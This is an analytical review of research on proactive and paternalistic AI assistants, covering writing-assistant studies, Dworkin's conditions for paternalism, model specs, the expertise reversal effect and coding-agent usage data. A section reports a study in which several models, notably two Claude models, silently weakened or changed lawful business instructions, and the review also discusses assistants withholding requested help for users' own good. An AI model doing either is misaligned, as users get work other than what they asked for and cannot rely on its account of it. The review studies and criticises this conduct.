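Takeover is easiest to see in creative writing, where part of the point is to produce something of one's own. In *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 15 people each outlined two stories in 45-minute sessions. A second participant played the AI, mostly by choosing among suggestions from a language model. In one session the writer received ready-made next sentences, and in the other, questions and plot ideas, which they couldn't paste into the story.

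Writers reported more autonomy and a stronger sense of ownership with the questions. They also thought the questions had improved their writing more, though people are poor judges of their own learning, as the students who practised with GPT Tutor showed. Across the sessions, writers who accepted more suggestions felt less autonomous. This would make sense if people feel they lose part of a story each time someone else contributes to it. Interruption alone wouldn't explain it, because a rejected suggestion interrupts as much as an accepted one.

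Writers also found the sessions with questions more mentally demanding and felt more hurried. One said they had to work out the AI's storyline and then how to fit it into their own, which broke their train of thought. A question takes more thought than a finished sentence, which a writer can judge at a glance. Replacing finished work with hints may therefore make writers feel less that the AI is taking over, but disrupt them more.

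People sometimes feel ownership of only part of their work. One of the writers said that ownership lay mainly in the idea, and didn't mind the AI completing some of the text. Similarly, a participant in *AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) welcomed suggestions about phrasing, but felt as if "my territory was invaded" by unrequested ideas for a story's theme. The accountant may likewise be happy for an assistant to correct her spelling or lay out her tables, but not to explain to the directors why profits fell.

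AToM CoWriter is a writing assistant that prepares suggestions whenever the writer stops typing for 20 seconds. In the first of two small studies, 11 engineers wrote one short story with it and another with an ordinary chat assistant. Some disliked AToM CoWriter's initiative. One called it "meddlesome" but also found it helpful that the AI was thinking in the background, and described this as "a very selfish feeling". Another said the thought process had value in itself, so better suggestions wouldn't have answered that objection.

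Even so, the engineers' ratings of control and ownership didn't differ significantly between the two assistants, and the engineers felt better able to express themselves with the proactive one. Eleven people are too few to rule out a moderate loss of control, but Yoshida and colleagues explain the result by suggesting that someone who has spent effort writing a request may feel obliged to use the answer, whereas an unrequested suggestion is easy to discard. If so, unrequested help might sometimes leave people freer than requested help, as long as it is unobtrusive.

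In the second study, ten engineers used two versions of the assistant and left most of the suggested edits from both unopened. They opened 7.4 per cent of the edits from the version that used only the text, and 20.5 per cent from the version that also took account of how they were typing and editing. The difference wasn't significant after a correction for multiple tests.

Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, found a similar pattern when 16 people used proactive assistants in their own writing for a week. Participants decided what each assistant should do and when it could step in. For example, an assistant might suggest evidence when the writer paused after an unsupported claim. Participants still often ignored the assistants to keep their flow. They found suggestions less intrusive when they took up little screen space and didn't tell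 the writer what to do. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much each of these features mattered.

### What repeated prompting does

Even good suggestions can become tiresome if there are too many. The writers in the storytelling study received an average of about 16 per session, or one every three minutes, and several complained that frequent suggestions broke their flow. One worried that they would draw an author away from the intended topic. In the study of AToM CoWriter, even a small red dot showing that a suggestion was ready sometimes made people feel hurried, although they could leave the suggestion unopened.

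*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (Xie and Qi, 2026) asked 12 people how often an AI system should comment on their social media feed. Nine preferred comments after several minutes of browsing to comments only on request or after every refresh or long scroll. One said the most frequent comments would feel "like someone looking over my shoulder", which is an objection to being watched as well as interrupted. People also wanted more initiative when they were browsing idly and less when they were comparing products to buy. They were reacting to descriptions, so these findings have some of the same limits as the scenarios about presentations.

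Frequent suggestions may also make people pay less attention to the important ones, as may have happened with Claude Code's permission prompts. But none of these writing or browsing studies varied the number of suggestions at random, so they can't show how many are too many. A suggestion every three minutes may be too frequent for someone writing fluently and too rare for someone who is stuck.

### People who want the assistant to go first

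Some people prefer an assistant that doesn't wait for a request, often because they don't know what to ask for. Eight of the 15 storytellers said the AI was especially useful when they were blocked. Writers also typed about 20 per cent faster after a suggestion than their session average. This isn't strong evidence that the suggestions unblocked them, because the people playing the AI used pauses and frowns as cues to offer suggestions, and writers tend to speed up after a pause anyway.

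Xie and Qi, who work at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, compared an AI system that started the conversation with one that waited for the user to start it. They gave 28 people a feed in which about 80 per cent of the posts came from two or three categories, such as food and fashion. Half of them saw a button after about 20 posts. Tapping it brought up an observation about the feed and a few clickable suggestions for changing the feed. The other half had a chat box with the message "How can I help you?"

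The people with the proactive version looked at 7.4 categories on average, compared with 4.1 for those with the chat box. They didn't feel less in control. They rated their control at 5.14 out of 7 on average, against 4.89 in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Only half of the other group had used the chat box within five minutes, and four people later said they hadn't known what to say. When Xie and Qi asked this group whether they would have preferred the AI to speak first, 11 of the 14 said yes.

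That question encouraged people to say yes, and only five are recorded as explicitly saying the same thing in the interviews. Besides speaking first, the proactive version was the only one with clickable suggestions, and a chat box with the same menu might have worked just as well. The proactive version was also fairly unintrusive, because nothing happened until the person tapped the button, and new posts then appeared gradually among the old ones.

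The setting may explain some of the warm reception. Scrolling through pictures of food doesn't test anyone's competence, and few people think of a feed as something they have made, so two of the three causes of rejection are weak here. The third is also weak if the person is bored and has no train of thought to interrupt.

*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a task that requires more effort. In the experiment, 66 people worked on sliding puzzles in which they had to clear a path for a red car. One group could press a button for help. Another set a timer before each puzzle, and if they did nothing for that long, the AI took over and made the number of moves they had chosen in advance. A third group had no help. The time people took and the moves the AI made both reduced their bonus payment.

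The two groups with help did about equally well, but the timer group rated the AI as more helpful (5.0 out of 7, against 4.1). This difference was not significant (p = 0.097) until Luo and colleagues adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got. That adjustment is questionable because the timer could have affected both.

The timer group had also agreed to the help in advance, even if they didn't choose the exact moment, so in a sense they had asked for it. This may be why one of them described an AI that moved the pieces itself as "a gentle nudge rather than taking over completely". Some people in the button group, who hadn't seen the AI do this, suggested that it should step in when they were struggling. One person in the timer group would have preferred a button.

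How people work may affect whether they want help they haven't asked for. Luo and colleagues asked the group without help when they would have wanted it. Ten of the 12 who planned their moves wanted help only on request, while five of the nine who worked by trial and error wanted it to arrive after failed attempts. A planner who pauses may be thinking several moves ahead, so an assistant that treats the pause as a sign of trouble may interrupt their planning. For someone working by trial and error, a pause more likely means they have run out of things to try.

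People who accept an assistant's initiative may still object to how it helps. *Pro²Assist* (2026) describes a smart-glasses assistant that guides people through practical tasks without waiting for questions. Of the 20 people who tried it, 11 found it minimally intrusive and four found its help somewhat long or excessive. Most of the four had done the task before. They thought the timing and content were right but wanted the help to be shorter.

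Even the same person can want more initiative from an assistant in some situations than in others. A developer in the JetBrains study complained that the suggestions were "not always necessary" and were annoying to dismiss, but wanted the assistant to move a failed edit into the chat panel without asking first.

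## When help becomes paternalistic

An assistant is paternalistic when it understands what people want but does something else for their own good. People may object to this even if they find the assistant's help neither distracting nor insulting. Both withholding help and giving unwanted help can be paternalistic.

### Dworkin's three conditions

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party treats another paternalistically, by doing something or by leaving it undone, if three conditions hold:

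1. The act or omission interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The person has not consented to it.
3. The reason for it is a belief that it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise serve their good.

It is hard to show that an assistant has interfered with a user's choice when it only withholds help. A stranger who declines to write the accountant's script doesn't restrict her freedom, because she has no claim on his time. But companies sell assistants as products that do what their users ask. If an assistant would normally write the script but holds back so that she will learn Python, it makes a decision that was hers to make. Whether withholding help counts as interference therefore depends largely on what the user could reasonably expect. If a student picked a product because it was sold as a tutor, giving hints doesn't interfere with the student's choice.

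The third condition concerns the reason for acting, and it isn't clear that a program acts for reasons in the ordinary sense. It is usually easier to consider the reasons of the people who trained or instructed it. Bastani and colleagues told GPT Tutor not to reveal answers so that students would learn, which is the kind of purpose Dworkin means. A company that shortened its assistant's answers to cut computing costs would have a different purpose, even if it told users that shorter answers would make them think.

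### Soft and hard, means and ends

In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him only long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes hold him back anyway. On the soft view, paternalism can be justified only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary (Arneson, 1998, *Paternalism*).

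Suppose the accountant tells an assistant to delete a folder that holds the only copy of last year's invoices. A soft paternalist would have the assistant ask whether she knows it is the only copy. Refusing for her sake after she says yes would be hard paternalism.

How much interference soft paternalism permits depends on which choices it counts as voluntary. A trainee who asks for the answer at midnight is tired, impatient and used to getting answers quickly. If those conditions make his request involuntary, many ordinary requests are involuntary too, and soft paternalism would permit nearly as much interference as hard paternalism does.

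Philosophers also distinguish weak paternalism, which overrides the means a person has chosen, from strong paternalism, which overrides their ends. The trainee wants to become a programmer, and asking for finished scripts is a poor way to become one. An assistant that withholds them to help him reach that goal is weakly paternalistic. The accountant doesn't want to program, so an assistant that makes her learn is strongly paternalistic.

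This distinction is separate from the one between soft and hard paternalism. If the trainee understands exactly what he will lose and asks for the finished script anyway, withholding it is hard paternalism, even though doing so serves his own ambition.

### Errors, intrusions, manipulation and refusals

An assistant can be annoying without being paternalistic. The table lists five ways the accountant's request for a script could go wrong.

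| What the assistant does | What this is |
|---|---|
| Understands that she wants a script, but sends a lesson because learning would be good for her | Paternalism |
| Misreads her message as a request for a lesson | Honest error |
| Sends the script, then keeps interrupting her with tips about spreadsheets | Intrusion |
| Claims falsely that other products can't read her bank's files, so that she will keep her subscription | Manipulation |
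| Refuses because the script would hide income from the tax office | Refusal for the sake of others |

Paternalism can involve an error too. The assistant in the first row may be wrong that the lesson would do her good, but it understood her request and set it aside, whereas the assistant in the second row was trying to do what she asked.

Manipulation and paternalism can occur together. An assistant that falsely tells a user it can't write Python, so that she will have to learn, deceives her for her own good. Refusals often have mixed reasons. An assistant might withhold dosage information to protect the person asking, or someone that person might give the medicine to. One way to separate these reasons is to ask whether the assistant would still refuse if only the person asking could be harmed.

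### Five cases

Dworkin's conditions give clearer answers in some cases than in others.

| Case | Interference? | Without consent? | For the user's own good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives hints when asked for the answer | Yes, if the user could expect the answer | Yes, unless the user chose a hints-only tutor | Yes, if the aim is learning |
| Fixes a bug it was not asked to fix | Slight | Yes | Only in the sense that working code is good for her |
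| Keeps urging a break | Little at first, more with repetition | Yes, especially after she says no | Yes |
| Delays an angry email | Yes | Yes, unless she switched the delay on | Yes, unless the aim is to protect the recipient |
| Refuses an answer because the user earlier asked to be made to practise | Yes | No, if the agreement still holds | Yes, on the user's own instructions |

In schools, a teacher usually decides that pupils will get hints instead of answers. This is still paternalism, but people generally accept more of it for children, who are less able to judge what they will need later. A teacher also knows the pupils and answers to their parents. None of these reasons would apply to an assistant that made the same decision for an adult trainee.

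The unrequested bug fix is a borderline case. Dworkin's entry opens with a shorter definition that requires interference "against their will", whereas the second of the three conditions requires only a lack of consent. If the programmer hasn't noticed the bug, fixing it isn't against her will, but she hasn't consented to it either. The assistant is acting on a guess about what she wants, so "overreach" seems a better word than "paternalism". If she had told it to leave the rest of the code alone and it fixed the bug anyway for her benefit, all three conditions would clearly hold.

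A single suggestion to take a break can inform the user's decision, and she can ignore it. If she says no and the assistant repeats the suggestion every ten minutes, it wears her down by making her return to a question she has already answered. Each message is as mild as the first, so a designer who examined them one at a time would miss the problem.

How long the assistant delays the angry email matters, and so does whether she knows about the delay. A ten-second pause with a "send now" button is like stopping the man at the bridge, because it checks that she means to send it. Holding the email until morning while letting her believe it has gone is both hard paternalism and deception.

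A trainee who tells an assistant "no answers this month, even if I ask" is like Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and told them to ignore any later order to release him. An assistant that then refuses to give the trainee answers is following his instructions. If he said only that he wanted to practise more, a later request for an answer may mean that he has changed his mind.

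Even an explicit agreement may not cover every later situation. Suppose a fault in the trainee's script is stopping his company from paying wages. He was thinking of exercises when he made the agreement, and he would hardly want only hints while his colleagues wait for their money. It is also hard to decide how easily he should be able to cancel the agreement. If he can cancel it with one sentence, it gives him little protection from temptation, but if he can't cancel it at all, the assistant is in charge of him. A one-day delay before cancellation takes effect would be a compromise.

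### What people accept

*Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) studied how 305 people responded to different levels of initiative in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous action. Since the study contrasts the two, "soft" seems to describe how much initiative the system takes rather than whether the user's choice was voluntary.

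Harari and Amir's participants were about as willing to accept an unrequested draft as an offer of one. But people may object more when an assistant's work takes effect without their permission than when the assistant only drafts something unasked.

Mihale-Wilson also found that people did not always see the autonomous actions as reducing their autonomy. They may have resisted for other reasons, such as a fear of mistakes. A company therefore can't rely on users' sense of freedom to tell whether its assistant is overstepping. Broad acceptance also doesn't amount to consent, because even if eight people in ten would welcome a delay on angry emails, the other two haven't agreed to one.

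### The argument for limiting help

The experiments on lost practice suggest a case for paternalism on purpose. Someone who wants assistants to protect their users' skills could argue as follows:

1. Full help leaves some users less able than they would otherwise have been.
2. The ability is worth more to these users than the time and effort they save.
3. They ask for full help anyway, because they misjudge its cost or give in to temptation.
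4. The assistant can tell when this is happening.
5. If it gives less help, these users will do the work themselves.
6. An assistant may limit its help without consent if that would do the user more good than harm.

If all six premises are true, an assistant may sometimes give people less help than they ask for. Each is open to objection.

The experiments on learning had mixed results, so the first premise is true of some uses of AI and false of others.

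No experiment can determine whether the ability is worth more than the effort saved, because the answer depends partly on values. Maes's car owner and an apprentice mechanic would answer differently.

The students who practised with GPT Base misjudged how much they had learned, but an assistant could correct that mistake by telling them, without withholding anything. Temptation is harder to deal with, because people can know that an answer will do them no good and still ask for it. But someone who knows they do this can ask in advance for hints instead of answers. And someone with a deadline tonight may have a good reason to want a quick answer.

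The assistant will often be unsure which users are learners. Suppose withholding a script takes 20 minutes from a user who only wants the script, but gives a learner practice worth 10 minutes. By Horvitz's formula, the assistant should withhold the script only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the user is a learner (20 ÷ (20 + 10) ≈ 0.67). Even then, many opponents of paternalism would object that a benefit to learners doesn't make up for time taken from everyone else, as the formula assumes.

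People who don't get an answer may not do the work themselves. Some will turn to another assistant, which is usually easy to find. Others may give up and get neither the answer nor the practice.

The last premise is moral. As Arneson summarises the case for it, if one can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. He gives two replies. The first is that a policy of permitting paternalism may do more harm in the long run than a strict refusal to permit it. The second is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy even when its consequences are good. The first reply is especially strong for assistants, because a company that trains a misjudgement into its model affects millions of people, while a tutor who makes the same misjudgement about a student affects one.

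Most of the evidence for the first three premises supports gentler measures just as well as it supports withholding help. An assistant can tell the trainee that he will learn less from a finished script, offer a hint beside it and let him choose. The argument for withholding help is stronger for a school or an employer, which can have the authority to require practice and can say openly that it is doing so.

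### Shaping people by helping them

Measures against over-reliance can be paternalistic too. Buçinca and colleagues, for example, tested a 30-second wait. If a company added this wait to its product without asking users, it would be interfering with them for their own good, which would be paternalistic even if the wait worked. The case would be different if a hospital made doctors wait before seeing an AI diagnosis, because the wait would protect patients.

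Removing every such measure wouldn't free users from influence. An assistant that always gives the full answer at once affects what people practise and how long they expect a task to take. A designer chose that behaviour, perhaps because users rated it highly, and the people using it may never have considered an alternative. They haven't consented to its effects on their skills, just as they wouldn't have consented to the effects of hints.

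The two kinds of influence are still not equivalent, because someone given a full answer can ignore it and try alone, though that takes some discipline, while someone given only a hint has no way to see the answer. Giving people the full answers they ask for also doesn't override their choices, so it isn't paternalistic. The company is still partly responsible for the habits those answers foreseeably encourage.

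### What a person would endorse on reflection

Askell and colleagues try to avoid both problems with the test described earlier, that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Under this test, an assistant presumes that people want what they asked for, such as code without a lesson, unless they have said they want to improve.

Their second exception is broader, covering cases where Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest, even if the person hasn't said so. For example, if someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can keep providing it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. This is hardly paternalistic, because Claude adds to the help without withholding any of it. The example is less useful for deciding how to help the trainee, because the finished script may itself replace the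 practice he needs.

Elsewhere in the constitution, Askell and colleagues tell Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the user's way. The constitution also warns against assuming too much about what someone "really" wants. These passages favour advising users over substituting Claude's judgment for theirs, but they don't specify whether Claude or the user should reflect on what is good for the user.

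The simplest way to find out what a user would endorse is to ask them and let them think about it. If the assistant hasn't asked, it has to predict their answer. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes two standards for judging someone mistaken. Internal paternalism uses a standard within the person's own outlook, including the outlook of their "true" or "ideal" self, while external paternalism uses one from outside it. The constitution's test is internal in form, but an assistant that knows little about a user may fill the gap with general views about what is good for people. It would then be applying an external standard and attributing it to the user.

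The result also depends on how many requests the person considers at once. Suppose the trainee loses half an hour of practice with each script he hands over. He might happily accept that before a deadline, and again the next week. After 40 scripts he has missed 20 hours, which he might not endorse. An assistant that applies the test to each request separately could approve every one and still contribute to a pattern he would reject.

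It is also unclear when the reflection should happen. After three years of handing his scripts over to the assistant, the trainee may have lost interest in programming and be glad he never spent his evenings on it. If the assistant had made him practise, he might be a programmer by now and equally glad of that. Each policy helps shape him into someone who approves of it, so his later approval can't show which was right.

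An assistant has little evidence about any of this, since a single conversation reveals little about whether the user regretted earlier ones. Anthropic had the same difficulty when it looked for conversations in which Claude might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. In one example, Claude drafts a cover letter that stresses qualifications the person isn't fully confident in and leaves out what really motivates them, and they send it as written. Anthropic saw only snapshots of people's interactions, so it measured the potential for harm and could not confirm that harm occurred.

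The company behind the assistant may also earn more if people rely on its product, so it has a reason to prefer a high estimate of how much reliance they would endorse. This is another reason for the assistant to ask the user whenever the answer matters and asking takes little effort. When the assistant can't ask, an explicit request is better evidence of what someone would endorse than a theory about their deeper wishes.

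### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI faces the same problem in its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The overview of the *Model Spec* (2025) already included the aim of empowering users. In October 2026, the company reorganised the text around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

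Three of the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec bear directly on paternalism. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports how OpenAI explains them. Faithfulness to human intent, the foundational value, means understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected, respecting social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on.

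These values support the same response for the accountant, but they can conflict for the trainee, as can the parts of a single value. Giving him the finished script respects his ability to choose but does little to develop his ability to act for himself. Reliable work and attention to his circumstances could likewise mean either a correct script or a patient lesson.

OpenAI writes that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. For example, a user might regret sending an angry email, so the model can raise this and help them reflect. But it should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision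 they have already made.

Under the constitution, whether reliance is acceptable depends on a prediction of whether the user would endorse it on reflection. In the Model Spec, such a prediction gives the model a reason to speak, but the decision stays with the user. The practical difference may be small, since the constitution also says Claude should raise concerns and then respect the user's decision. But the Model Spec more clearly rules out an assistant that withholds an answer because it assumes the user would thank it later.

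*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also makes most of its rules defaults, which users and developers can change. This reduces the risk of paternalism from the company. OpenAI said earlier that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality at a very broad level. The same argument applies equally to a company's view of what is good for each of its users.

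Mowshowitz finds the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and says the answers to many of its new examples are too obvious to guide a model through difficult cases. The angry email is arguably one of these examples, because few people would object to a single "are you sure?" A harder case would be a user who has regretted three such emails, has asked the assistant to stop the next one, and now insists that it send the fourth at once. The passage about predictions doesn't settle that case, because the user has actually made two conflicting decisions.

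### Changing the task without saying so

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested one kind of failure. The study gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business instructions, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or writing a personnel policy, and counted how often a model weakened or altered the instructions without disclosing the change.

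| Model | Instructions silently changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4 |
| All 13 models other than the two Claude models | 5.8 |

The two Claude models made such changes in 70.8 per cent of the legal tasks, and the others did so in 19.9 per cent. AlShikh then challenged 65 of Claude's changes over four turns of conversation. In about three-quarters of them, the model admitted that it had substituted its own judgement. These admissions are weak evidence about why it made the changes, since models often agree with a user who keeps pressing them.

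These changes are paternalistic if the aim is to keep the user out of legal trouble, but a model that softens a personnel policy may be protecting the employees, and one that softens payment terms may be protecting the other party. Askell and colleagues object to making such changes silently, whatever the motive. They say Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is holding back, and they list an unexplained "watered-down version of the task" among the failures they want it to avoid. If the assistant says it has softened a clause, the user can restore the original. Otherwise, she may send out the contract believing it contains the terms she negotiated.

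## How expertise and familiarity change the help a person needs

What people already know affects how much an assistant should tell them and how much it can safely do for them. If an assistant softens a clause in a contract without saying so, a lawyer will probably notice and won't need the clause explained, while a shop owner may need the explanation and still miss the change. The evidence on these two points seems to conflict. Education researchers find that people need less help as they learn more, but in Anthropic's usage data, experts hand more work to a coding agent than novices do.

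### The expertise reversal effect

Beginners usually learn more from worked examples, which show every step of a solution, than from solving problems alone. As they gain expertise, this advantage shrinks and can become a disadvantage, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect.

The usual explanation concerns working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Someone who has never calculated the resistance of a circuit has to remember the values, the rules and the goal while guessing what to do next. A worked example removes the guessing and leaves room to learn the method. Someone who already knows the method still has to read the example, compare each step with their own way of doing it and decide whether any difference matters, which takes attention they could have spent on practice.

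Motivation may be another reason novices and experts need different help. *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a Learning & the Brain article for teachers, suggests that support makes novices feel more competent but can make experts feel less autonomous.

*Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment* (Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues, 2006) tested the effect with 185 students on introductory engineering courses. A week before the lesson, the students took a 12-point test on electrical circuits. Those who scored 7 or more averaged 9.8, and the others averaged 4.5. A computer program then taught everyone to calculate resistance.

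Some students saw a worked example before each matching practice problem, and others tried each problem before they saw the matching example. A third group started with a complete example and then supplied one more step of the solution each time, a method called fading. The table gives average scores, out of 12, on new problems with the same structure.

| Prior knowledge | Example first | Problem first | Fading |
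|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 11.52 | 10.76 | 10.93 |
| Higher | 11.25 | 11.84 | 11.67 |

Students who knew less did best when the example came first, while students who knew more did best when the problem came first. The differences between these two orders were small (0.76 and 0.59 points), partly because nearly everyone scored close to full marks. The interaction between arrangement and prior knowledge was statistically significant, but by a rough calculation from the averages and their spread, neither difference on its own is clearly larger than chance would produce.

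The reversal did not appear on harder problems, which used the same principles in a different order. Students with more prior knowledge did much better on these, averaging 8.6 out of 12 against 4.8, but students at both levels scored slightly higher with the example first. The experiment was a mild test of the theory, because the first two groups got the same number of examples and problems and only the order differed. Reisslein and colleagues cite an earlier study that followed trade apprentices through a longer course on relay circuits. Worked examples were better than problem-solving at first, but lost their advantage as the apprentices gained experience.

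The effect looks stronger across many studies. Learning & the Brain reports a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues that combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. More support raised results by 0.505 standard deviations among learners with little prior knowledge, enough to move an average learner to about the 69th percentile. It lowered results by 0.428 standard deviations among those with more knowledge, enough to move an average learner to about the 33rd. The effect was largest in higher education and smaller in languages and the humanities.

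The help a person needs may also depend on how clear the rules of a subject are. *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy* cites research in which worked examples of legal and clinical cases helped advanced learners as well as novices, possibly because legal and clinical skills take longer to master. *Rethinking pre-training* describes an experiment that gave 136 university students concept maps and a glossary before they solved problems. This preparation reduced unnecessary mental load even for students who already knew more. The result counts against assuming that basic material always burdens people who know it, though lower mental load doesn't necessarily mean better learning.

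The "experts" in this research are mostly students who know somewhat more than their classmates. In the circuit experiment, seven correct answers to elementary questions put a student in the higher group. The accountant knows far more about reconciliation than those students knew about circuits, so the theory predicts that basic guidance will be even more redundant for her, though these experiments don't test people like her. If an assistant explains what reconciliation is before mentioning her bank's unusual date format, she has to read through the explanation to find the one useful line.

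### The assistance dilemma

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study computer tutors, call the broader problem the assistance dilemma. A tutor has to decide when to give a learner information and when to withhold it. Giving too much deprives the learner of practice, but giving too little can leave them stuck or repeating a mistake.

*Assistance dilemma*, a page by the learning-research centre LearnLab, quotes Koedinger and Aleven, who describe the dilemma as a central battleground of the "education wars". One side favours direct instruction and drill, and the other wants students to discover more for themselves. Koedinger and Aleven don't expect research to prove either side right. They want researchers to separate different kinds of assistance and find the best amount of each, given the lesson's goal and how much the student knows relative to it.

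A worked example and a ready answer both show a complete solution, but they can have opposite effects on learning. Novices learn well from worked examples, while the students who practised mathematics with GPT Base did worse in their exam. One likely reason is that the students who saw an example first in the circuit experiment still had to solve a similar problem afterwards, whereas a student who copies a chatbot's answer to a practice problem has nothing left to solve.

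An assistant could therefore show the trainee a complete, annotated script for a different job, such as matching hotel bookings with card payments, and leave him to write the ledger script. A hint such as "check how the dates are stored" might be less useful at this stage, because it means little to someone who doesn't know that a program can treat a date as ordinary text. Once he can write simple scripts, he would probably learn more by trying first and seeing a solution afterwards, as people did in the fencing experiment.

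### What experts hand over to agents

In Anthropic's June 2026 study of about 400,000 coding sessions, the assistant did more work per instruction for users who knew more about the task. Claude rated each user on a five-point scale from novice to expert. A typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert.

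These figures exaggerate the effect of expertise, because experts also bring different tasks. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9 per cent more actions and 13 per cent more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this compounds to about 1.4 times as many actions and 1.6 times as much output, compared with unadjusted ratios of 2.4 and 5.3.

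Experts' sessions also ended better. Under its strictest measure, verified success, Anthropic counted a session only if Claude judged that the user had achieved their aim and found firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or saved code. Anthropic also looked separately at sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, and counted them as abandoned if they failed and produced no code. The table gives percentages of sessions, adjusted for the kind of task and user.

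| Outcome | Novice | Users with more expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15 | 28–33 (intermediate to expert) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77 | 91–92 (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4 | 15 (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60 | 80–81 (intermediate to expert) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19 | 5–7 (all other levels) |

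Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the problem seems to bring most of the benefit. Working in software made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for everyone else.

These are correlations from a company's study of its own product, and Claude produced both sets of ratings from the same transcripts. The ratings also overlap, because Claude treated asking for checks as a sign of expertise and passing tests as evidence of success. A user who asks for tests could raise both scores even if the finished script is no better than anyone else's. Another sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user. If a session goes badly because the assistant has misunderstood the task, a competent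 user may look like a novice.

The first objection applies less to the measure of partial success, which doesn't require passing tests, and the gap on that measure is smaller but still clear. But Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards, so a script that passed its tests and then miscounted refunds at the end of the month would still count as a success in these data.

### What changes with experience of the tool

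People also let an assistant act without approval more often as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the assistant run with no manual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By about 750 sessions, users did so in over 40 per cent.

But experienced users also interrupted more. People with around ten sessions stopped the assistant in about 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced people in about 9 per cent. A turn is the work that follows a message from the user. Anthropic seems to have taken these figures directly from usage records, so they don't depend on a model's rating of anyone's skill.

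Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise the assistant. New users approve each action in advance, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. This could be an improvement, because people often approve prompts without reading them.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful monitoring than it first appears. Users who are asked to approve every action can stop the assistant by refusing. Without those prompts, they can stop it only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if people intervened no more often overall. Users also interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions from users in general, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17 per cent came when the assistant was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 per cent, the person already had enough help to carry on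 alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes a less favourable view of the figures and states in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Experienced and new users may also be different kinds of people. Someone who disliked the assistant would be unlikely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group probably includes more people who were comfortable with it from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users see more prompts partly because prompting was the default setting.

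Anthropic has since made automated checks the default on several plans, so many new users start by giving the assistant the freedom that experienced users once chose to give it, whether or not they have learned when to step in. The February figures can't show how well these new users manage.

### Less guidance but more delegation

The findings from classrooms and coding agents are compatible because they concern different kinds of help. A worked example shows a person how to do something, while an agent does it for them. The accountant already understands reconciliation, so she doesn't need it explained. That knowledge also makes it safer for her to hand over the coding, because she can say exactly which entries should match and can recognise a wrong total.

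Another difference is that the education experiments tested what people had learned, while Anthropic looked at whether they finished a job. Koedinger and Aleven's two considerations, the goal and the person's knowledge relative to it, also apply to assistants if finishing a job can be the goal.

| Domain expertise | Wants to finish the job | Wants to learn |
|---|---|---|
| High | Short explanations. The assistant carries out detailed instructions and returns results the user can check. **Example: the accountant and her script** | A problem to try first, with a solution or feedback afterwards. **Example: an experienced programmer studying an advanced technique** |
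| Low | Questions that help the user specify the job, with work in short stages and checks the user can understand. **Example: a shop owner who needs a contract** | A worked example of a similar problem, followed by practice. **Example: the trainee and his script** |

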